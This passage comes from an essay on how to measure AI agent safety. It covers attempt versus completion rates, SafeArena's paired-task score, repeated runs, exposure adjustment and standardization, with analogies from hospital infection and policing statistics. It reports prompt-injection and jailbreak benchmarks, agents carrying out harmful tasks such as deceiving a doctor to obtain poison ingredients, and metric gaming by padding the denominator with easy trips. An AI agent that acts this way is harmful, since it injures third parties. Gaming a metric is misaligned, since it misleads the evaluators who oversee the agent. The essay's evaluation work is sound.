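The last column, which reports the software check, changes the ranking again. o3-mini has the lowest rate of the four models by this check but the highest by the language-model judge that produced the unsafe rates. The judge included failed attempts, while the software counts only harm that it can find afterward, such as a deleted file. Failed attempts probably explain much of the gap, but not all. The judge can also recognize harmful text, which the software cannot. The judge also missed real damage in 14% to 15% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and in about 7% for the other two models.

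### Attempts and effects in a simulated bank

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a simulated bank whose rules forbid transfers over $1,000 and splitting larger payments to get around that limit. They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same requests with and without a tool for making transfers. Llama's written answers never broke the rules when it had no tool, but with the tool it broke them in 12% to 85% of scenarios, depending on how the request was framed.

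The study counted attempted violations in runs where software blocked forbidden transfers, and completed violations in runs where the software allowed them. On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of scenarios and completed a violation in 41%. Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions.

That conclusion does not follow, because nothing blocked the transfers in the runs that produced the 41%. Dividing 41 by 82 does not give completions per attempt either, because the figures come from different runs. The model must have behaved differently in the two conditions, or the researchers counted violations differently. The paper's example suggests that the model behaved differently. When asked to move $2,000, it tried to send the whole sum if the software would block the transfer, but made two $1,000 payments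 if the software would allow it. Yet the prompts were identical and the model ran without randomness, so its first request should have been the same both times.

A cleaner design would record the request and the result in the same run. If software intercepted every forbidden transfer and worked out what the transfer would have done, each attempt would have a known effect and nobody would lose money.

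### Pairing each harmful task with a harmless one

Tur and colleagues pair each harmful task in SafeArena with a harmless one that has similar wording and needs similar skills. For example, an agent may have to send a shop owner a threat through the contact form in one task and a thank-you message in the other. If the agent can send the thank-you message, its failure to send the threat is more likely to be a choice.

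Their normalized safety score (NSS) counts only the pairs in which the agent completed the harmless task:

NSS = 1 − ΣR(S)R(H) / ΣR(S)

S is the harmless task in a pair and H is the harmful one. R is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not, and the sums run over all pairs. Suppose an agent is given 250 pairs and completes 100 of the harmless tasks and 30 of their harmful twins. Its score is 1 − 30/100 = 0.70, usually written as 70. The 150 pairs in which it failed the harmless task do not affect the score.

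This removes tasks that are always beyond the agent, but not failures that come and go. Suppose an agent never refuses and completes each task with probability p, independently of every other task. Out of N pairs, it can expect to complete pN harmless tasks. It will also complete a share p of their harmful twins, or p²N, so

NSS ≈ 1 − p²N / pN = 1 − p

An agent that never refuses scores 80 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 10 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Under these assumptions, pairing the tasks has no effect, because success on the harmless task doesn't predict success on its harmful counterpart.

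At the other extreme, success could depend entirely on the kind of task. An agent that can use the contact form would then always manage both messages, and if it never refused, it would score zero however few tasks it could do. Real agents fall in between. Qwen-2-VL is a useful check because it refused only 0.7% of harmful tasks. It completed 26.0% of all harmful tasks, so its score would be about 74 if success on the two tasks in each pair were independent. Its actual score was 21.5, so the pairing removed most of the credit for inability but left about 21 points of it.

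The same reasoning applies to the other models. On the pairs that count, an agent that completed every harmful task it did not refuse would have a score equal to its refusal rate. A score above that rate includes credit for failed attempts.

| Model | Refused | NSS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 55.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 35.7 | +5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 11.4% | 34.0 | +22.6 |
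| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 31.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2-VL 72B | 0.7% | 21.5 | +20.8 |

Llama-3.2-90B refused about a third as often as GPT-4o but scored slightly higher. Refusals seem to account for nearly all of GPT-4o's score and only about a third of Llama's, so a version of Llama that made fewer mistakes would probably score well below GPT-4o. Tur and colleagues nevertheless describe Llama as the safer, though less skilled, alternative.

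GPT-4o completed about 86 harmless tasks, so its score has a margin of error of around 10 points, and the 2.3-point gap between the two models could easily be due to chance. The refusal rates also cover harmful tasks in general, while the score covers only those whose harmless twin the model completed. Refusal can differ between these two sets. Claude's difference is negative, so it must have refused less often on the tasks included in its score than on harmful tasks overall.

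Another way to include ability is to combine it with safety in a joint score. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), for example, uses the harmonic mean of harmless-task success and one minus the harm score. An agent that never refuses and succeeds with probability p on both harmless and harmful tasks scores 2p(1 − p). A weak agent therefore no longer scores well just because it fails at harmful tasks, but an agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets the same score, 0.18, as one that succeeds 90% of the time.

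### Repeating the runs

If failures vary from run to run, evaluators can give the agent k independent runs at each task and count the task as completed if any run succeeds. The score for the agent that never refuses then falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, five runs lower it from 70% to about 17%, much closer to the zero it should get.

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran each task five times with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome refusals. Mistral Large 2's average harm score was 67.4%, below GPT-4o's 70.7%. When they counted only the highest-scoring run of each task, Mistral's score rose to 90.8% and GPT-4o's to 83.7%. Mistral was therefore capable of more harm than its average score indicated.

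Keeping only the best run also understates an agent's willingness to refuse. An agent that refuses at random half the time, and otherwise always succeeds, will complete 97% of harmful tasks at least once in five runs. That is the right figure for judging the risk from a persistent criminal, who can ask again, but it poorly describes how the agent responds to one request.

*RedTeamCUA* (2025) tests computer-use agents against planted instructions. It reports both attempt rates and success rates, along with the share of attacks that worked in at least one, at least two and all three runs. Suppose one agent always completes half of the attacks and never completes the rest, while another has a 50% chance of completing each attack. Both average 50%, but the three shares are all 50% for the first agent and 87.5%, 50% and 12.5% for the second. *RedTeamCUA* found that some attacks worked in all three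 runs.

Repeating runs cannot help when an agent fails for the same reason every time, as o1 did when it ignored the output format. The attempt rate is more useful in such cases if the agent's actions or reasoning show what it was trying to do, but a malformed command may not show that. Tang and colleagues found that rewording the instructions about how to respond could change the share of answers in which phone agents did nothing useful. Some apparent inability may therefore be a poor fit between the model and the test.

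### The objection that an attempt is not harm

A blocked bank transfer costs nobody any money, so a company that puts permission checks around its agent can reasonably say that users should judge the whole system, including the checks, by its effects. Attempts are also harder to measure than effects. Software can confirm that a file is gone, but someone has to interpret an unfinished series of clicks, and changing the threshold for what counts as an attempt moved Claude's rate on SafeArena from 36% to 81%.

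The objection is correct for measuring damage already done, and evaluators should use completions weighted by severity for that purpose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores severity separately from rule-following. In one of its examples, an agent changes a customer's booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking number. No harm results, but the agent broke a rule meant to stop thieves. In another, one agent occasionally misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which takes seconds to fix, while a second agent permanently deletes shared documents twice. Counting all attempts or violations equally would miss this difference in severity.

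The attempt rate is more useful for forecasting. If an agent keeps attempting the same share of tasks and learns to finish every task it attempts, its completion rate will rise to its attempt rate. For GPT-4o mini in the WASP setup above, the completion rate would rise from 0% to about 54%. This is an upper limit and, like the forecast for robot A, it assumes the agent's conduct stays the same, so evaluators should measure attempts again for each version.

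Some evidence suggests that willingness does not simply follow from ability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on their developer. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero, at −0.14 for one measure of safety and 0.26 for another. A developer's choices seem to matter more than general capability, although this comparison cannot show which choices.

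Refusal rates alone are not enough to compare models, because many now refuse everything in the easier tests. In one test that Wang and colleagues examined, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not rank those 11 against each other.

### Results from 2026

Newer agents are less likely to be harmless just because they can't complete harmful tasks. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) gave five phone-operating agents harmful tasks on real devices. All except GPT-5.4 completed at least 78% of the tasks and almost never refused. For agents like these four, attempt and completion rates are nearly the same, so correcting for ability changes little.

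Ability still varies with the task. In a larger test of 144 tasks, nine agents succeeded most often at fraud and scams, because many of these need only ordinary steps such as sending a message. Most did worst at unfair business practices, where Seed-2.0-Pro succeeded 8.3% of the time. A low success rate for one kind of harm therefore does not mean an agent will be safe with another.

*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) studied attacks on websites that pass through a coding agent. Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build let through 38 to 40 of 44 harmful consequences and completed 76% to 83% of legitimate task attempts. The researchers checked whether each attack that failed did so because of a refusal, a harmless rewording of the request or a botched command. Execution failures explained the differences between agents, and similar failures disrupted legitimate work. The agents differed by only one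 or two cases, which is weak evidence about which is safest, but the study found no sign that any of them selectively rejected attacks.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tests attacks that arrive through an agent's skills, which are reusable packages of instructions. To account for ability, it counts attacks only in runs where the agent also completed the user's original task, and it found that attacks still often succeeded in these runs. This restriction can leave very little data. Claude Code running the MiniMax-M2.7 model had an attack success rate of 100% in one category, but that rate was based on three runs, and the Wilson interval for three out of three is 44% to 100%.

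Defenses need the same check, because they can stop attacks by making the agent less able to do anything. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, report a defense under which no planted instructions succeeded. In one test, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B completed 86.2% of tasks with this defense, compared with 18.5% with an earlier defense that prevents the planning model from seeing the screen.

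### How many benchmarks measure usefulness

Most agent-safety benchmarks do not report enough to separate willingness from ability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 of them, published between 2023 and early 2026. It classed 24 as measuring only safety, 12 as reporting safety and usefulness separately, three as combining them in one score, and one as testing whether agents refuse legitimate requests. The count of 24 may be somewhat too high, because it includes AgentHarm, which has a harmless version of every task. The paper's own tests used 50 of AgentHarm's harmful tasks per model. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.6 both had an unsafe score of 6%, but the published comparison gives no refusal rates or harmless-task scores that would show whether these low scores came from unwillingness or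 inability.

Those tests were part of a check on whether different benchmarks give similar safety rankings. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). They conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a safety ranking.

Failing to find agreement among these four benchmarks is weak evidence that benchmarks disagree. Only 11 models had results on all four, and two of the benchmarks used just 50 cases per model. On InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow planted instructions, ten of the 11 models scored zero, so it could hardly rank them. The benchmarks also cover different risks, and a model that refuses to help criminals may still follow planted instructions.

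GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed none of the planted instructions in InjecAgent but essentially all of those in AgentDojo, which tests the same risk. Li and colleagues treat this as a real weakness in models that follow instructions too readily. The two tests differ, but such a complete reversal could also come from a scoring error, such as reading AgentDojo's success flag backwards, so the result needs checking.

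## When the agent chooses its own exposure

Train drivers do not decide which signals are red, so dividing their errors by the number of red signals they meet hides none of their decisions. Many agents have more control over their exposure. A delivery robot plans its route, and an office assistant decides whether to open a confidential file. If such an agent rarely has an opportunity to commit a violation, the reason may be good judgment, which a per-opportunity violation rate does not measure.

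### The objection

The objection has three premises:

1. Safety includes staying out of danger as well as behaving well in it.
2. An agent's exposure depends partly on its own decisions.
3. Dividing violations by opportunities takes the number of opportunities out of the score.

It follows that the per-opportunity rate gives an agent no credit for decisions that keep it away from hazards.

The case for counting avoidance as safety is partly arithmetic. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that lose track of safety constraints during long tasks, analyzes the chance of a violation at each opportunity, given that none has happened yet. If that chance never falls below some fixed ε, the probability of getting through K opportunities without a violation is at most (1 − ε)^K, which shrinks toward zero as K grows. An agent with a 1% chance of a violation at each opportunity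 has a 10% chance of at least one in 10 opportunities, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. Meeting fewer hazards therefore makes any imperfect agent safer.

Agents can also reduce their exposure deliberately, as the adaptive planners in the *R-HTN* study did by steering around forbidden zones. Lyu and colleagues measure risk exposure time partly to distinguish agents that anticipate hazards from those that avoid them by luck.

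The last premise is true by construction, but the problem is worse than it implies. An exposure-adjusted metric can penalize an agent for avoiding hazards, as well as fail to reward it, because the hazards the agent cannot avoid may be the hardest ones.

The argument therefore shows that the per-opportunity rate is not a complete measure of safety. It does not justify going back to violations per episode, where an agent that avoids hazards through good judgment can get the same score as one that never meets them because its battery is flat.

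### Four cases

Suppose a robot's motors fail and it spends 100 jobs parked at the depot. The objection gives no reason to credit this robot, because it never decided to avoid anything. Its per-opportunity rate is undefined, which accurately reflects how little anyone knows about how it behaves at the doorway.

The objection is much stronger for a driver who takes a longer and safer road. Suppose the short road crosses 40 junctions and the long one crosses 10, and the driver crashes once in a million junctions on either road. A million trips would produce about 40 crashes on the short road and 10 on the long one, so choosing the long road prevents three-quarters of the crashes without changing the rate per junction.

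When an assistant declines risky requests, its violation rate depends on whether the evaluator counts all the requests it receives or only those it carries out. Suppose the assistant receives 100 risky requests, declines 90 and carries out 10, breaking a rule in 5 of them. Its rate is 5% per request received and 50% per request carried out. Only the 5% rate gives the assistant credit for declining. Li and colleagues' survey of robot safety describes another measure based on requests received, the rejection rate, which is the share of hazardous instructions that an agent refuses. They report values as low as 10% for leading systems. None of these rates measures whether the assistant also declines harmless requests, which takes a separate test.

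The last case is a skilled agent that seeks out needless danger. Suppose one robot breaks the rule on 1% of its doorway visits but goes through the doorway ten times per delivery, while another breaks it on 5% of visits but goes through only once per delivery. The objection is right in this case, because the first robot has the lower violation rate per opportunity but twice as many violations per delivery (0.10 against 0.05).

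### Exposure the task requires

These cases differ in whether the agent needed to meet the hazard. Required exposure is the opportunities an agent has to face to complete its task, and avoidable exposure is the rest. The earlier formula for violations per completed task can separate them:

violations per completed task = (required + avoidable opportunities per completed task) × violations per opportunity

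For the wandering robot this is (1 + 9) × 0.01 = 0.10, and for the clumsier one it is (1 + 0) × 0.05 = 0.05. The driver on the long road has removed 30 avoidable junctions from each trip. The parked robot has no avoidable exposure, but it has also missed all its required exposure, so its jobs remain undone.

To measure required exposure, an evaluator needs a reference, such as the fewest doorway visits in any run that completes the delivery. The evaluator must also decide how much extra time or expense is acceptable. A doorway is probably avoidable if the detour around it is 20 meters, but not if it is 2 kilometers.

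Even experts can misjudge what a task requires. Hospitals try to use fewer urinary catheters, tubes that drain the bladder, because they can let in infection. *Successful reduction of urinary catheter placement for correct and incorrect indications* describes a program at one hospital that cut insertions without an accepted medical reason from 2.2% of patients to 0.6%. Insertions with an accepted reason fell much further in absolute terms, from 17.6% to 9.7%, although the patients seemed similar in both periods. Much of the exposure that had looked necessary was apparently avoidable. But some patients may have gone without a catheter they should have had, and we can't rule that out from counts of insertions.

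### Fewer catheters and a higher infection rate

Hospitals usually divide catheter infections by catheter-days, the total number of days patients spend with a catheter in place. This exposure adjustment can hide the benefit of removing catheters. *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (Wright, Kharasch and colleagues, 2015; first printed in 2011) compared two denominators before and after a US hospital group tried to reduce catheter use.

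| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter-days per patient-day | 0.36 | 0.28 | −22% |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 28.2 | 23.2 | −18% |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.79 | 8.28 | +6% |

Patients had fewer infections overall, but the rate per catheter-day rose slightly. The identity used for the robots also holds here. Before the program, 0.36 catheter-days per patient-day × 7.79 infections per 1,000 catheter-days gives 2.80 infections per 1,000 patient-days. Afterward, 0.28 × 8.28 gives 2.32.

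The usual explanation is that staff remove catheters from the healthier patients first. Suppose patients who need a catheter get 10 infections per 1,000 catheter-days and patients who could do without one get 2. A hospital with 10,000 catheter-days of each kind has 120 infections, or 6 per 1,000. If staff then remove every unnecessary catheter, 100 infections remain in 10,000 catheter-days, or 10 per 1,000. The rate rises even though there are 20 fewer infections and no patient gets worse care.

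The 6% rise in the real study could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The fall in infections per patient-day is better established (p = 0.02). Nursing units that reduced catheter use also tended to have rising rates per catheter-day, and this association was statistically significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the usual measure missed an improvement, and weaker evidence that the measure worsened for the group as a whole. Sicker patients may not be the only cause. In the hospital where justified insertions fell, the average catheter stayed in for 7.4 days after the program, up from 5.8, though that difference could also be due to chance. The daily risk of infection changes with the length of use, so longer use could also affect the rate.

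The same problem arises in hospitals with central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. *Denominators matter* (2015) describes a hospital whose intensive care units had tried to avoid using them. Three of the hospital's five adult units were below the 15th percentile nationally for central-line use. The remaining lines were concentrated in sicker patients, which raised the infection rate per line-day. The paper proposes dividing infections by patient-days instead. US guidance from 2022, *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, lists both kinds of denominator and notes that patient-days may be better where urinary catheter use has fallen a lot.

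### Comparing different sets of cases

The catheter example is one case of a general statistical problem. Suppose two delivery robots, E and F, receive the same 1,000 jobs, 800 of which require crossing the building. F always uses the doorway. E takes a back route whenever it is open, but the back route closes at rush hour, when the corridor behind the doorway is crowded. E therefore uses the doorway only for the 200 rush-hour crossings.

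| Robots that would reach the doorway | Jobs | Violations by E | Violations by F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| Only E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only F | 600 | 0 | 30 |
| Neither | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| All jobs | 1,000 | 40 | 90 |

E breaks the rule on 40 of 200 visits (20%) and F on 90 of 800 (11%). But on the 200 jobs that bring both robots to the doorway, E's rate is 20% and F's is 30%. E handles the doorway better and also avoids it more often. The per-opportunity rate ranks E behind F because most of F's visits are when the corridor is nearly empty. E commits 50 fewer violations than F, 20 because of better handling and 30 because of avoidance.

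Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin set out this way of sorting cases in 2002 and called it principal stratification. Each row of the table is a principal stratum, a group of jobs defined by what would happen with each robot. A job's stratum does not depend on which robot is assigned to it, so comparing the robots within a row is fair. Comparing all of E's visits to the doorway with all of F's mixes the effect of the robot with a difference between the jobs, because which jobs lead to a visit depends on the robot.

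Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives a medical example with invented numbers. A drug raises quality of life by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it. But treated survivors average 700 points and untreated survivors 750, so the drug appears to do harm. The treated average includes many patients who would have died without the drug, and they average only 600.

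Medical researchers cannot fill in such a table directly, because each patient gets only one of the treatments. In *Principal Stratum Strategy*, Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers generally cannot identify the members of a stratum even after a trial ends, and cannot verify most of the assumptions needed to estimate effects within one. One of their examples is whether a drug that prevents prostate cancer also affects how severe the cancer is. The proper comparison covers only men who would get cancer with or without the drug, and nobody knows who they are. Comparing everyone who was diagnosed is valid only if the drug has no effect on who gets cancer, but the drug is meant to prevent it.

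Statisticians disagree about whether such a group is worth studying. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that researchers do not know who belongs to it, in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that a landmark HIV vaccine trial had used the method for its primary analysis. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the group may be very small or empty, which makes it a poor basis for decisions.

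These difficulties are less serious for software agents. An evaluator can start both robots from the same saved state in a simulator and see which reach the doorway. The group can still be small. An agent that acts partly at random may also reach the doorway in one run and not in the next, so one pair of runs is not enough to tell which row a job belongs to. The robots may also arrive in different conditions. If F comes in too fast to stop, its speed is part of its behavior, and adjusting for speed would hide a real fault.

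*Conditional separable effects* (2020) proposes an alternative to strata that relies only on assumptions that later experiments could disprove. The method splits a treatment into a part that affects whether the intermediate event happens and a part that affects the outcome directly. For many drugs that split is hypothetical, but engineers could install F's doorway controller in a robot with E's route planner. In the example, this hybrid would visit the doorway 200 times and have 60 violations. Evaluators could use the opposite hybrid to learn how well E's controller handles quiet hours, which they cannot learn from E's own record.

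### The dispute over police stops

Researchers have argued about this problem most sharply in studies of racial bias in policing, many of which use records of police stops to test whether officers use force more often against minority civilians. An officer who decides whether to use force has usually also decided whether to make the stop, much as a robot decides both whether to go to the doorway and how to behave there.

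*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that comparing force per stop across racial groups can hide discrimination. In the invented example below, officers stop everyone involved in a serious incident. They also stop minority civilians, but not white ones, for some minor incidents. They use force in 20% of serious stops and 5% of minor ones, whatever the person's race.

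| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with police | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for minor incidents | 0 | 300 |
| Uses of force | 20 | 35 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 8.75% |
| Force per encounter | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Officers used force on 15 minority civilians whom they would not have stopped if those civilians had been white. Yet per stop, officers seem to treat minority civilians much more gently than white civilians.

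Knox and colleagues sort encounters into the same four strata as the robots' jobs: those where officers would stop a civilian of either race, only a minority civilian, only a white civilian, or nobody. They assume that police record every use of force, and that officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass. They also assume that force is at least as likely in stops officers would make regardless of race as in discriminatory ones, and that encounters with each group are comparable after adjusting for recorded facts such as place and time.

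Under these assumptions, a simple formula corrects the comparison for minority civilians whom police stopped:

effect of race = force rate in minority stops − force rate in white stops + ρ × force rate in white stops

Here ρ is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In the example, ρ is 300/400, or 0.75, so the effect is 8.75% − 20% + 0.75 × 20% = 3.75%. This is the correct answer, equal to 15 of the 400 minority stops.

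Stop records contain almost no information about ρ, so researchers must get it from other sources. Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, using values of ρ of about one-third from earlier research. The standard analysis implied that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race, and the corrected estimate was about 56,000. The estimated discriminatory share of force against these groups rose from 10% to 39%. They later reported in a *Corrigendum* (2026) that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some comparisons for Black civilians, which slightly affected those estimates but not the conclusions.

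If researchers could count all encounters, for example with traffic cameras, they could find the overall effect without ρ. They would multiply each group's force per stop by its stops per encounter, then subtract one product from the other. In the example, this gives 8.75% × 40% − 20% × 10% = 1.5 percentage points. This is the same identity used for the robots, with the decision to stop as the exposure. The two groups' encounters would still have to be comparable.

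In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that analyzing a selected group is often legitimate. Their main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people the police have arrested. The arrests may be discriminatory, but they happen before the prosecutor sees the file. Researchers can therefore measure discrimination in charging if two conditions hold. The first, subset ignorability, requires that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the file described them as Black or as white. The second, overlap, requires that every type of case include people of both races.

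The reply works best when different people make the two decisions. Gaebler and colleagues accept that police use of force is a harder case, because the same officer often makes both decisions and it is hard to imagine the civilian's race changing partway through the encounter. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo responded in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that records shaped by biased stops can still lead to drastic underestimates of discrimination. The two sides disagree partly about which question to ask. A fair measure of the prosecutor's bias leaves out bias in arrests, and *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues that the decision to stop someone may be the largest part of discrimination by police.

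Both conditions also apply to robots. If a dispatcher assigns the routes, comparing robots per doorway visit is reasonable once the evaluator adjusts for differences between the visits. If the robots choose their own routes, the evaluator has to record everything that both makes a visit harder and affects which robot turns up. For E and F, recording crowding is enough. The correct comparison is at crowded times, when E breaks the rule on 20% of visits and F on 30%. E never visits in quiet hours, so overlap fails then and the result applies only to rush hour.

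Gaebler and colleagues also point out that analysts choose where such a process starts. An analysis that starts with the arrest covers different decisions from one that starts when an officer first notices someone. Likewise, an evaluation that starts at the doorway measures only handling, while one that starts when the robot receives the job also covers its choice of route.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, recommend comparing the groups' overall risks as a ratio, which they say needs weaker assumptions. In the example the ratio is 3.5/2.0, or 1.75. A ratio is easier to estimate because researchers need only the relative number of encounters with each group. If police meet both groups equally often, the 35 and 20 uses of force give a ratio of 1.75, whatever the total number of encounters.

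### Padding the denominator

An agent that can choose its exposure can also improve its score by adding easy opportunities. Suppose a robot has to pass one crowded doorway per job and breaks the rule there 20% of the time. It then makes nine needless trips through an empty doorway, breaking the rule on 1% of them. Its rate falls from 20% to

(0.20 + 9 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 2.9%

while its violations per job rise from 0.20 to 0.29. The score has improved by 85% and the robot does 45% more harm.

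Like a failing robot's retries, the extra trips lower the rate because they are easier than the other visits. They also add violations unless they are perfectly safe. If engineers trained a robot to minimize V/N, the training would favor needless trips even if nobody intended it to, especially after an early violation that more trips could dilute.

Something similar happens in hospitals, though probably not on purpose. In *The case for a population standardized infection ratio (SIR)*, Fakih, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied 84 US hospitals. A standardized infection ratio divides a hospital's infections by the number predicted for it, so a value below 1 means fewer infections than predicted. One hospital had 33 catheter infections against 52.06 predicted from its actual catheter-days, a ratio of 0.63. But it used catheters 33% more than predicted for a hospital of its kind, which raised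 its predicted infections and made it look better than it was. With the predicted amount of catheter use, the predicted infections fall to 39.16 and the ratio rises to 0.84.

Evaluators of agents could make the same correction by dividing all violations by only the required opportunities. The padding robot then scores 0.29/1, or 29%, which is worse than the 20% it would have scored without the extra trips. If the 200 rush-hour crossings are the only required doorway visits, E scores 40/200 (20%) and F scores 90/200 (45%), so E's better score reflects both its handling and its route. But the parked robot again scores a perfect zero, so the score is safe to use only alongside the task success rate.

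The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of required exposure. Fakih and colleagues predict catheter use with a model based on other hospitals, so if most hospitals overuse catheters, the prediction includes the overuse. They also warn that the model may not account for the needs of hospitals with unusual patients, and that the ratio doesn't count infections caused by replacement devices. Similarly, a robot's back route could have its own hazards.

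### Reporting exposure and conduct separately

The natural reply to the objection is to publish both opportunities per task and violations per opportunity. Avoidance then shows up in the first number, so dividing by opportunities no longer hides it. Hospitals can already do this with two ratios from the CDC, the US public health agency. The standardized utilization ratio compares a hospital's device use with the predicted amount, and a second ratio compares its infections with the number predicted for that device use. Across the hospitals that Fakih and colleagues studied, the ratio was 0.90 for catheter use and 0.84 for infections. Multiplying the two gives 0.76, the infection ratio for the whole patient population.

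Judging a hospital by the combined ratio instead of the infection ratio can reverse the result. Fifteen hospitals used fewer catheters than predicted but had more infections than predicted for the catheters they used, and seven of them had a combined ratio below 1. Fourteen hospitals used more central lines than predicted but had fewer infections than predicted for the lines they used, and eight of them had a combined ratio above 1.

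Reporting visits per job alongside the violation rate answers the complaint that exposure adjustment gives no credit for avoidance, but it doesn't solve the selection problem. Robot E visits the doorway 0.20 times per job and has a violation rate of 20%, while robot F visits it 0.80 times per job and has a violation rate of 11%. A reader would correctly conclude that E avoids the doorway more, but might also conclude that E handles it worse, which is wrong. To prevent that mistake, the evaluator has to report the violation rate separately for crowded and quiet visits, or test both robots on a set of visits fixed in advance.

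Publishing both numbers also doesn't make anyone act on them. Fakih and colleagues note that US hospitals can lose money over their infection ratios but have no financial incentive to improve their utilization ratios. A developer competing on a V/N ranking would have just as little reason to build a robot that takes the back route.

Adjusting for exposure matters more when agents differ more in their exposure. *Denominator Doesn't Matter* (Horstman, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared 120 US veterans' hospitals during a period when device use was stable. Ranking them by infections per device-day gave nearly the same order as ranking by infections per patient-day, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96 for three kinds of infection. Likewise, if two agents meet about the same number of hazards per task, counting failures per hazard instead of per task will rarely change which one looks safer.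 However, agents that meet the same number of hazards can face different mixes of easy and hard ones.

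## Giving every agent the same hazards

Direct standardization corrects for differences in the mix of hazards. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates between towns whose residents differ in age. They find the rate in each age group, then average the groups using the same weights for every town. For agents, the groups are types of hazard:

standardized violation rate = Σ w(h) r(h)

Here r(h) is the agent's violations per opportunity for hazard type h, and w(h) is the weight of that type. The weights add up to 1 and are the same for every agent.

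Suppose two other agents, A and B, each meet 100 hazards, but most of A's are easy and most of B's are hard.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations at easy hazards | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Violations at hard hazards | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Pooled rate | 14% | 25% |
| Standardized rate, equal weights | 30% | 17.5% |

B is safer on both types of hazard, but its pooled rate is nearly twice A's because it met so many hard ones. Equal weights reverse the ranking, as would any other set of weights used for both agents.

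Standardization removes this bias but adds noise. A's 50% rate on hard hazards comes from only ten cases, yet equal weighting makes it half of A's score. The 95% margin of error on A's overall rate grows from about 7 points to about 16. The margin on the 12.5-point difference between the agents is about 17 points, so these records don't establish that B is safer. If an evaluator had given each agent 50 hazards of each type and found the same rates, the margin on the difference would have been about 11 points, small enough to tell the agents apart.

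The hazards within each type also have to be similar. If A's ten hard hazards were milder than most of B's, the standardized rates would still make A look safer than it is. Dividing hazards into narrower types reduces this problem but leaves fewer encounters in each type.

Weighting cannot help if an agent never met one of the hazard types. Suppose A had met 100 easy hazards and no hard ones. Its rate for hard hazards would be 0/0, and with equal weights its standardized rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, which could put it above or below B's 17.5%. An evaluator could compare the agents on easy hazards alone, but would learn nothing about how they compare on hard ones.

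Such gaps are common in data collected for another purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed old records of agent evaluations for signs of cheating. It warns that benchmarks may differ in which models they cover and how many samples they include, and that its figures are not absolute claims about any model's behavior. A more dependable solution is to test agents on the hazards they haven't met.

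### Starting at the hazard

To test delivery robots at the doorway, an evaluator could run a reference robot in a simulator, save the state whenever the robot comes within a few meters of the door, and start every robot from those saved states. A robot that could never have found the doorway then has as many opportunities to act unsafely there as one that always finds it.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, does something similar on a test track. It drives cars at set speeds toward a child-sized dummy that moves out from behind parked vehicles. The test fixes the driving conditions beforehand, instead of adjusting for differences afterward as the matched human benchmarks for robotaxis do. But it covers only the scenarios its designers thought to stage.

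The 700 phone screens that Tang and colleagues collected serve the same purpose for software agents, because every model had to act in the same risky situations. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) takes some of its test cases from interrupted runs. The researchers let an agent begin an ordinary desktop task, stopped it after two or four steps, and saved the screen. Another model then proposed the next action. *OSGuard* tests guardrails, which are models that approve or block an agent's actions before they happen, but evaluators could also start agents from saved states.

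Of the 324 cases in this test, 217 come from interrupted runs. People labeled each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labeled 79.9% of the cases correctly. Its published scores imply that it caught about 69% of the unsafe actions.

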